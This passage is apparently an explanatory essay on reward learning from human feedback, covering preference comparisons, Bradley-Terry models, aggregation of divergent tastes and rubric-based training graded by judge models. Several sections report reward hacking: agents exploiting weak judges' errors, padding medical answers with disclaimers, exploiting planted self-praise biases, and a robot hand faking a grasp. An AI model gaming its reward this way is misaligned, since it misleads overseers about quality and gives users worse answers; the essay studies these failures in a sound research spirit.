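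One of the researchers used COACH to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, and TAMER learned three of them. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the trainer knew the algorithm and chose techniques that suited it. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can behave suboptimally even with advantage feedback. They proved that a modified version converges with advantage feedback and two other kinds.

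COACH makes good use of praise that falls as the agent improves, but this pattern would be dangerous for an agent that maximises reward. If a trainer praises improvement and ignores behaviour that has become normal, such an agent could earn more reward by getting worse and then improving again.

### From live signals to finished clips

Researchers extended both methods to larger problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version of COACH that learned behaviours in the video game Minecraft from raw screen images. A person still had to watch the agent and respond within moments. Christiano and colleagues had already avoided this by asking people to compare short recorded clips. The most similar form of feedback in everyday use is now probably the approval button in a chatbot, though users press it only after reading an answer.

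## Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues used a program to cut clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent attempts and show them to a person in pairs. The person chose the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or said that they couldn't compare them. Each comparison usually took three to five seconds, and the person didn't have to score the clips or explain the choice.

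The team chose comparisons because people made them much more consistently than they gave scores. On simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked better even than exact scores from a program, probably because the scores varied so much in size.

### From choices to scores

The reward model is a neural network that gives a number to each moment of a clip. Adding these numbers gives the clip a total. The Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the totals a and b of two clips into a predicted choice:

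P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If a is 2 and b is 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73, so the predicted probability that a person chooses clip A is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the network to maximise the predicted probability of the choices people made. The penalty for each choice is −ln P, which here is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. A pair marked as equal counts as half a choice for each clip. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people marked as incomparable.

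The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. Clips with totals of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as clips with 2 and 1, so the comparisons don't show whether either clip is any good, and the team rescaled the rewards to average zero. They also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so the predicted chance that someone prefers the clip with the higher total is never more than 95 per cent, however large the difference.

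While the policy trains on the predicted rewards, people have to keep comparing clips of its new behaviour. When the team collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### The backflip

Agents trained with 700 comparisons from a person performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all eight simulated robot tasks. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agents beat a standard agent trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, they never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

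All these tasks have a known reward, and the people comparing clips had a one- or two-sentence description of the goal. The results show that a reward model can recover a goal from people's choices, which is easier than capturing a style.

The backflip is closer to a test of style. A simulated one-legged robot used 900 comparisons to learn to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the movement. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a reward that the researchers wrote by hand in two hours, which multiplied a term for rolling backwards by a sum that included the robot's height. A robot trained with this reward also learned to flip, but the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant".

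The researchers both made the comparisons and judged the flip's elegance, so this is anecdotal evidence from one robot. Still, it is what one would expect if people can recognise an elegant flip more easily than they can write a formula for one. The method also depends on what people can see. In another task, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping an object.

### From clips to text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to writing style. A language model continued short extracts from books, and people picked the best of four continuations, judging them on either positive sentiment or vivid physical description. After training on about 5,000 of these choices, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's at least 86 per cent of the time. Training on 20,000 choices instead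 made almost no difference.

These evaluators often disagreed. On the sentiment task, even the researchers, who shared an understanding of it, picked the same continuation as each other only about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The researchers agreed with the hired evaluators 38 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues warn that testing a model with the same people who trained it shows that it learned to please them, but not that their judgements capture what matters.

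The reward for a text y written in reply to x included a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained and the original model give to the text. The penalty grows as the trained model moves away from the original. It limits overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors, and here it was also part of the specification. People judged only the style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

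*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the approach to models that carry out users' requests, and the approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that nearly everyone who trains on preferences still reduces them to pairs of a chosen and a rejected text and fits the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers may also collect ratings, but they keep them separate.

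The reward models and the sources of the choices have changed more. Some reward models are now generative, meaning they write out a judgement instead of only producing a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger ones train better policies, even when the reward model is already bigger than the policy, and that a reward model's accuracy on familiar data does not by itself predict how well it trains a policy. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines learned preferences with written criteria.

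Language models also make many of the comparisons. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which trains a reward model for storytelling, had several language models vote on pairs of stories and kept only the pairs on which the models largely agreed. This removes careless labels, but also pairs on which tastes differ.

### What a choice leaves out

Someone may prefer one story to another for its rhythm, its ending or just its shorter length, but the choice alone doesn't show which. The reward model has to infer the reason from many choices. Lambert points out that its single score has to cover tone, format, length, taste and much else, along with the effects of the evaluator's culture and the screen on which they saw the texts.

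A choice also omits how strong the preference is and whether either option is good. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) note that a person who sees two bad clips can at best mark them as equal. In their method, people rate clips one at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good, so they can say that both clips are bad. The reward model learns only to put the clips in the same order as the ratings, so it doesn't learn whether "good" is slightly or vastly better than "neutral".

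Evaluators can also rate how much better one option is than the other. Early versions of the chatbot Claude learned from comparisons on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, so evaluators had to lean one way even when they had no preference. When developers reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected", they lose the information about how strong each preference was.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. One condition is that the person can rank any two options or judge them equal. Someone who says that two clips are incomparable violates this condition, and discarding the pair hides the violation. Lambert argues in *The Nature of Preferences* that the theorem's other assumptions are also doubtful here, because preferences change over time, even during a labelling session,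 and depend on how a screen displays the choices.

### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

When people have different standards, leaving out the strength of their preferences can reverse the result. Suppose 100 people compare an ornate version of a passage with a plain one, and all of them value the plain version at 0. Sixty mildly prefer the ornate version and value it at +1. The other forty strongly prefer the plain version and value the ornate one at −5.

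The reward model receives 60 choices for ornate and 40 for plain. To predict a 60 per cent chance of ornate, the Bradley-Terry formula needs a difference in score of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favour of ornate. An agent that maximises the score will write ornate prose for everyone, and the mean effect is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4.

The average reader would have been better off with plain prose. If the forty had disliked ornate prose only a little, at −0.5, the choices and the fitted score would have been the same, but the mean effect would have been +0.4.

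The formula makes more sense for one person who wavers than for many people with settled tastes. A person who wavers will rarely choose the option they like much less, so how often they choose ornate prose partly indicates how strongly they prefer it. Across many people with settled tastes, the same frequency measures only how many of them prefer each style.

Ziegler and colleagues' penalty makes the agent less extreme. If the original model writes ornate and plain prose equally often, the policy with the highest penalised reward writes exp(0.41/β) ornate passages for every plain one. At β = 1, 60 per cent of its passages are ornate, and at β = 0.1, about 98 per cent are. But the penalty doesn't help the agent tell readers apart, so at β = 1 someone who hates ornate prose still gets it 60 per cent of the time.

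A defender of majority choice could fairly object to trusting the −1.4 too much. The −5 depends on measuring one person's dislike on the same scale as another's pleasure, and people might exaggerate if stronger feelings counted for more. Even so, the 0.41 does not measure how much good the ornate version does.

### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a general result about this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model, such as the evaluator's identity, the day of the week, or which of two instructions the evaluator was following.

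In one imagined example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but badly harms those who need the money.

The theorem concerns the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. If people compare every pair equally often and the reward model can fit any scores, the model ranks the options in the same order as their Borda counts. With two options, this is a majority vote, but with more, the order of any two can depend on which other options are in the data.

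Suppose the 100 readers also see a clipped version, written like a telegram. The sixty rank the versions ornate, plain, clipped, and the forty rank them plain, clipped, ornate. The average share of people who prefer each version to another is then:

- ornate: (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6
- plain: (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7
- clipped: (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

The plain version now wins, although nobody has changed their preference between plain and ornate, and nobody likes the clipped version best. This result is better for these readers, but it came about only because of the choice of texts in the data.

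The sixty could make ornate prose win if they all falsely claimed to prefer clipped prose to plain. Plain would then fall to 0.4 and clipped would rise to 0.5, both below ornate's 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that evaluators can therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Someone paid by the hour to compare texts may not care enough to lie, but an interest group might.

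Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling ranks options correctly by average value if disagreement affects every option in the same way and the variation isn't too unusual. Ordinary carelessness may meet the first condition, but a style that some people love and others hate doesn't, because the disagreement is concentrated on that style. They further proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many there are. They don't conclude that strong feelings should always win, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

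### Where professionals agree

How much this matters for style depends on how much evaluators differ. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge advertisements, brand images, product videos, web pages and desktop apps made by AI models. The evaluators first chose between pairs of outputs, then rated each output from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the brief, usability and visual appeal.

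Evaluators agreed more about whether an output followed the brief than about its visual appeal. Different people made similar complaints about unreadable text and broken layouts, but their rankings of competent outputs depended more on personal taste. One evaluator called an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

Agreement among evaluators, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), also changed with the stage of the work. For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 for first ideas to 0.549 for final refinements, when evaluators were checking things such as typography. For web pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.333, apparently because every model's page was good enough by then and people chose the one they liked.

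Hopkins and colleagues conclude that models should be reliable where professionals agree and should let the user steer them where professionals differ. This is sensible, but the evidence is thin. Only about five people judged each field, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits the statistical significance of their results. They also ranked the AI models by pooling everyone's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which averages out the differences between professionals that they want to preserve.

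All five authors work for Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals that has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Contra Labs' sales page, *Creative Human Data*, offers AI developers feedback from these professionals to "fine-tune AI for style, tone, and taste", and also promotes the benchmark. A finding that taste varies and needs expert judges is good for that business. The low rates of agreement that Ziegler and colleagues found would suggest the same thing, so the commercial interest is a reason for caution more about the details than about the general pattern.

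### Keeping the disagreement

One response is to have the reward model learn a range of values for each text instead of a single score. In one version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, the model estimates a mean μ and a spread σ for each option, and predicts choices with

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Take two styles that both have a mean of 1, and compare each with a dull text that everyone values at 0. If a style has a spread of 1, people should choose it over the dull text 84 per cent of the time. If it has a spread of 3, they should choose it only 63 per cent of the time. A style that keeps losing some comparisons even to weak texts is therefore probably divisive.

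The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies. People had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. The share of variation that the text could explain was 0.89 for the helpful half and 0.77 for the harmless half, but only 0.53 for both together, so the method had detected that the data mixed two standards.

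They then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. A distributional model that judged each reply by the bottom 1 per cent of its range did so 13.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. The researchers did not train a chatbot with either reward model, so these figures show only how the models rank replies.

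This kind of caution is better suited to avoiding harmful answers than to judging style. An agent that judged prose by its worst likely reception would avoid ornate passages, which is right for the hundred readers above. But it would also avoid anything else that a minority dislikes, and could end up writing inoffensive prose that nobody much enjoys.

### A reward model for each person

If the agent knew each reader's taste, it could write ornate prose for the sixty and plain prose for the forty, for a mean effect of +0.6. But a separate reward model for each reader has only that person's choices to learn from. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried to compensate by getting more information from each example.

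In one system, a person comments on a few examples of an agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The person replies, and may change their mind, then comments on an example for which the system's predictions are especially uncertain. A language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour as that person would.

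In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples among its neighbours' orchards was behaving respectfully. Together they used 12 features, such as whether the agent stayed on its own land, and only one pair of people relied on the same set. Personal models built with a reflective dialogue averaged 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent without the dialogue. This measure weights respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Neural networks trained on a single person's labels also averaged 59 per cent, while a network trained on everyone's labels scored 48 per cent despite having 21 times as much data.

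Pooling did better where people agreed more. In a second study, nine people decided what a driverless car should do in moral dilemmas. The dialogue again raised accuracy, from 53 to 65 per cent. A pooled network reached 77 per cent, but it used 30 examples from each person, while the dialogue used only six. When the networks learned from images of the scenarios, pooled training reached 77 per cent and separate training 67.

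Reflection may have made the personal models more accurate partly because people adopted a standard they had just put into words. Several people said that the conversation had changed what they meant by "respectful", and they labelled the test cases after it. Blair and colleagues regard this change as an improvement, on the view that people construct preferences by thinking about them. In the jam experiment, however, stating reasons moved people's ratings away from those of experts. We can't tell from Blair and colleagues' study whether reflection made people's judgements better or worse, because nobody labelled the same cases before the conversation.

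Some works also have to be the same for everyone. A publisher prints one version of a novel, and a diver cannot perform a different dive for each judge. For such cases, Blair and colleagues describe another approach, which learns a reward model for each cluster of evaluators and then favours the cluster that would otherwise do worst. It would choose plain prose for the hundred readers, since nobody then does worse than 0. This makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to decide that the worst-off group should come first.

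### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, even with better ways of collecting and combining them. In the paper's account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a preference alone leaves out the values behind it. Some values may also have no common measure, so a person may be unable to say how much clarity a given amount of beauty is worth. A single reward would still set a fixed trade-off between the two, even though the person has none.

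They propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against each other. That probably includes a backflip, but not writing for millions of people with different purposes.

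The argument is especially strong for aesthetic judgements. Asking people which of two texts they prefer mixes taste, in Sibley's sense, with liking, because a reader can see that a passage is elegant and still prefer a funnier one. Diving judges, by contrast, apply a shared standard rather than voting for the dive they enjoyed most.

But somebody has to decide whether a particular text meets the standard for its role, and if no list of features can determine that, evaluators will still have to judge examples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who present their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive case, leave this problem largely open. They would change the question evaluators answer from "Which do you prefer?" to "Which is better for this purpose?", but researchers can still fit a Bradley-Terry model to the answers.

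For its 2022 work on training models to follow instructions, OpenAI gave its evaluators pages of guidance on how to rank answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Lambert considers such documents the specification that really shapes the labels. Companies rarely publish them, so outsiders can't check whether a trained model reflects the standard its evaluators were given.

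## Written criteria graded by language models

Developers can give their written guidance for human evaluators to a language model instead. This guidance is usually a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a person or another language model writes for each prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. This costs far less than paying people to compare texts, and anyone can read the criteria, whereas a learned reward model is hard to inspect. However, a rubric leaves out qualities that people can recognise but can't put into words (the articulability gap), and the judge model may misapply the criteria.

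### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward for an answer as

R = (sum of wₖgₖ over merits + sum of |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over faults) / (sum of all |wₖ|).

The weight wₖ of criterion k is positive for a merit and negative for a fault. The value gₖ is 1 if the judge model finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. An answer earns reward for each merit it has and each fault it avoids, and R always lies between 0 and 1.

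Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, for a ten-year-old, and the agent answers: "Sunlight is a mix of colours. Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue light reaches you from all over the sky." A rubric might score it like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Holds? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that air scatters blue light more than red | 5 | yes | 5 |
| States that sunlight contains many colours | 3 | yes | 3 |
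| Compares the effect to something familiar | 2 | no | 0 |
| Uses a technical term without explaining it | −2 | no | 2 |

The reward is 10/12, or about 0.83. A stricter judge model might count "scatters" as an unexplained technical term, which would lower the reward to 8/12, or about 0.67. With the original judge, the agent can raise the reward to 1 by adding that light bounces around like a pinball. If the agent then adds the false claim that the sky takes some of its blue from the sea, the reward stays at 1 because no criterion covers false statements.

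During training, the agent writes several answers to each prompt (16 in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments), and the algorithm raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average.

### Credit for things an answer does not contain

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from a collection generated by language models. For each field, the team used a cheap judge model, GPT-4o-mini, in one run and a better one, GPT-OSS-120B, in another. Three stronger models from different developers then marked the agent's answers against the same criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of this panel on 83 per cent of the medical criteria and 76 per cent of the science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92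 per cent in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share of the criteria for which the agent had just started to earn credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Under GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, most of the credit that the agent learned to earn late in training was therefore undeserved. These percentages cover only newly earned credit, so they don't mean that most of the agent's total reward was undeserved.

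The reward from GPT-4o-mini did not show this, because it kept rising almost to the end. On HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, the same agent's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The agent trained with the better judge kept nearly all of its gain. Larger agents, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much.

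The team sorted 53,447 of these mistakes into three kinds. In 36 per cent, the judge model gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29 per cent, for something that was on the right topic but was not what the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better judge model therefore seems to make fewer of these mistakes without much change in the mix.

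Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They show the agent the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

In the same check, the panel gave the untrained medical model's answers 0.75 when the model could read the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already meet most of the criteria when given them, which suggests that much of what it learned in training was to predict which points a rubric would contain.

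### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The second failure occurs even when the judge model applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical agent trained with the better judge and had the panel compare its answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained model. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained agent on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

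| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. It covered more of the subject but also contained more mistakes and much more padding.

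One possible explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight was for things an answer should include, such as particular facts, disclaimers or a clear format, and only 8.6 per cent was for things to avoid or verify. Over training, the share of criteria the agent satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for things to include, but fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for things to avoid or verify. The largest gain, from 26 to 60 per cent, was on safety disclaimers, which an agent can add to almost any answer.

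This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train an agent on rubrics with different weights to see whether its answers stayed short and accurate. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The team links the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the agent never trained on those rubrics, so the rubrics can't explain why its answers declined less.

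The final judges were also language models, which is a more serious limit. On individual criteria, the panel members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another, but no person compared the pairs of whole answers. The judges without the rubric also had detailed instructions, which told them to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible in medicine, but they penalise exactly what the trained agent had learned to do. The experiment therefore compares two specifications, the rubric and the judges' instructions, and the instructions deserve more trust because they are closer to what a patient would want.

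*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with other models. In medicine, two judge models without a rubric again preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in 94 per cent. In science, one judge preferred it in 1 per cent of pairs and the other in 90 per cent. A single judge model's preference without a rubric is therefore a poor measure of quality, at least in science.

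### Why faults are missing from rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics tend to list things an answer should include because people can name them. It is much harder to list all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false. This is a problem if Sibley is right that features can rule out an aesthetic quality but never establish it, because criteria about faults would then be the easiest to defend.

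The two claims are compatible because Sibley's concerns one condition at a time, and a single fault can rule out a quality even if nobody can list all the other faults that would. A prompt such as "Why is the sky blue?" limits what a good answer has to include, since only a few facts explain the colour, but it hardly limits how an answer can go wrong.

A broad criterion such as "contains nothing irrelevant" can cover many faults, but the judge model has to decide what is irrelevant. A narrow criterion such as "does not repeat a sentence" needs almost no judgement but catches almost nothing. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) mentions a taxonomy of recurring flaws in AI writing that includes clichés and unnecessary exposition. A program could search for known clichés, but recognising unnecessary exposition takes something like taste.

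Broad criteria may also fail to catch the faults they describe. Some of the medical rubrics required an answer to contain no medically incorrect statements, or something similar. The panel judged that the agent met 39 per cent of these criteria after training, up slightly from 36 per cent before, but the same judge models rated its answers as less accurate after training when they graded without the rubric.

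### Buying back lost points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum instead, because it lets an agent make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. After ordinary rubric training, a small model's score on HealthBench's own criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text.

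The proposed repair is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if all of them are met. Under the ordinary sum, an answer about the blue sky that leaves out the scattering of light but meets the other three criteria scores 7/12, or 0.58. If the two scientific facts form one group and the two points of presentation another, the same answer loses all 8 points for the science and scores 4/12, or 0.33. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a failure clause, such as a rule that delaying urgent care voids the credit. It reached 36.8, well above 26.0 but far below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42 per cent made no difference.

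Grouping criteria produces a compound criterion, and the most common mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found was giving full credit when only part of a compound criterion was met. A judge model that makes this mistake could cancel the benefit of grouping.

It also suits some tasks better than others. Good advice about fluids cannot make up for failing to send someone to hospital in an emergency, but an unusual voice may well make up for a weak plot in a story. The necromancer story that Spangher and colleagues' full model ranked first had full marks for voice and none for payoff, so a group that required both would have given it no credit. The method still did slightly better than the ordinary sum on two writing benchmarks (67.1 against 64.6, and 37.7 against 35.0), though language models graded those as well.

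### What judge models favour in stories

The reversal seen in medicine did not appear in writing. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judge models compare texts without a rubric, both chose the untrained model's writing in less than 2 per cent of pairs. Rubric training may work better for writing than for medicine, or the judge models may favour the same features that the rubric rewards. In the second case, their choices would be weak evidence of what readers would think.

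In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether training, which makes a language model's own writing more predictable, also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. They followed two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their untrained state through several stages of training. The trained models' stories became easier for an unrelated model to predict, by 7 to 9 per cent in one family and about 24 per cent in the other. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than a percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't exclude a shift of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

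The criterion "creative" was less reliable. Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words were in random order, and asked models which was more creative. The two untrained models chose the real story 95 and 88 per cent of the time. Every trained version failed. Most of them chose whichever text came first, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time. When asked which text was better, every version chose the real story at least 88 per cent of the time.

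Nik Khah and Bahreini think that this version of Zephyr took "creative" to mean "unusual". A rubric with the criterion "is creative" might then reward nonsense. These are small models by current standards, and a stronger judge may not make this mistake. Still, a designer could easily run the test for any judge model and any word in a rubric. It would not catch every problem, because the judges that passed it were poor at noticing when a story answered a different prompt (they were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50).

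Their other tendencies were less consistent. Training strengthened both families' preference for longer stories when the question was about creativity. When the question was which story was better, training shifted one family towards longer stories and the other towards shorter ones. A fixed correction for length would therefore help with some judges and questions and harm others.

Stronger models have trouble with some qualities too. In *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated 200 short Persian literary texts that five people had also rated. On average, the models' ratings correlated with people's at about 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. Showing the models rated examples, combining their votes and having them debate did not consistently improve the results. Many of the texts were a single sentence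 and the scale had only three points, so people's average rating of attractiveness may be too noisy for any model to match. If so, it would also be a poor target for a reward.

Judge models also respond to what they are told about a text. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), from the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, reports an experiment in which 556 people and several language models chose which of two texts better captured a given style, sometimes with the human and AI author labels swapped. Both groups favoured texts labelled as human, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong as the people's. In training, the judge usually treats every answer as the agent's work, so this bias should affect all answers equally, but it matters more if an agent can pass its writing off as a person's.

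### When training finds a judge's habits

A judge's habit harms training only if the agent discovers it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted habits in a judge to see when that happens. Their reward was an ordinary judge model's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a chosen feature, such as certain words, a certain format or praise for the answer itself.

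On a set of instruction-following tasks, the agent began to exploit the bonus for certain words at about step 116, the format bonus at step 301, and the self-praise bonus at step 478. The order matched how often each feature occurred in good answers early in training. The favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary training reinforced them anyway. Self-praise was more common in bad answers. In two of the eight settings that Wang and colleagues tried, the agent did not exploit the bonus during the run.

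A trial run of 400 steps would therefore have shown no harm from the judge's bias toward self-praise. But an agent trained on medical prompts with the self-praise bonus ended with a HealthBench score of 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without it and 42.8 for the untrained model.

### Rubrics that favour expert writing

In September 2026, researchers at Meta tested judge models on academic prose, according to Novaknown's news article *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). They removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Judge models preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judge used a rubric that a language model had written for the task, the replacement scored higher every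 time.

The rubric thus strengthened the preference for machine writing. Meta attributes this to its first rubrics, which rewarded breadth and surface fluency and penalised experts for deliberate omissions. This resembles what Mahmoud and colleagues found in medicine, since a criterion that rewards including a point gives no credit for a good decision to omit it.

Meta's remedy starts with passages written by experts and alternatives written by a model. The researchers revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages score higher than the model's, train the agent on the resulting rubrics, and repeat the process with the improved agent. In a preliminary check on papers not used in the revisions, seven rounds of revision raised the average difference between the expert's score and the model's from −4.2 to +2.76. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a later Meta paper by Li, Jin and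 colleagues (2026), presents training on expert-aligned rubrics as a way to improve how AI research agents communicate.

Novaknown reports large gains in two of three kinds of writing. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the trained agent scored 9.6 on sections of papers, and its score on stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Its score on Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while a commercial model without this training scored 7.9. Meta attributes the weak Wikipedia result partly to the model that judged the agent during training.

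These scores come from rubrics that the same method produced, so they may favour Meta's agent, as Meta's researchers acknowledge. The human evidence consists of 38 judgements. Researchers who compared sections written for their own papers preferred the trained agent to its untrained version 16 times to 2, and readers of stories did so 19 times to 1. This is strong evidence that the training improved the writing. But both tests compared the agent only with its untrained version, so they don't show whether expert-aligned rubrics work better than ordinary ones, or whether people like the agent's writing as much as an expert's.

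The method also assumes that the expert's passage is always better. If the agent wrote a better introduction than the expert, the procedure would treat that as a fault in the rubric and revise the rubric. It might also produce criteria that merely identify human writing. These risks are reasonable for now where experts are clearly better than the agent.

### Changing the criteria during training

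Other remedies are meant to stop the agent from settling on a trick that a fixed rubric always rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step. The grader scores all answers to the same prompt against the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. An agent that opens every answer with a tidy list to satisfy "well organised" then earns credit for it only some of the time.

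Yang and colleagues trained agents with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on other benchmarks with a stronger judge. Without dropout, which removes some of each rubric's criteria, the largest agent averaged 28.2 in medicine and 50.4 in science over the last third of training. Removing about half of each rubric raised the averages to 30.1 and 57.4. Removing 60 per cent led to a slightly lower score in medicine than removing nothing, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters.

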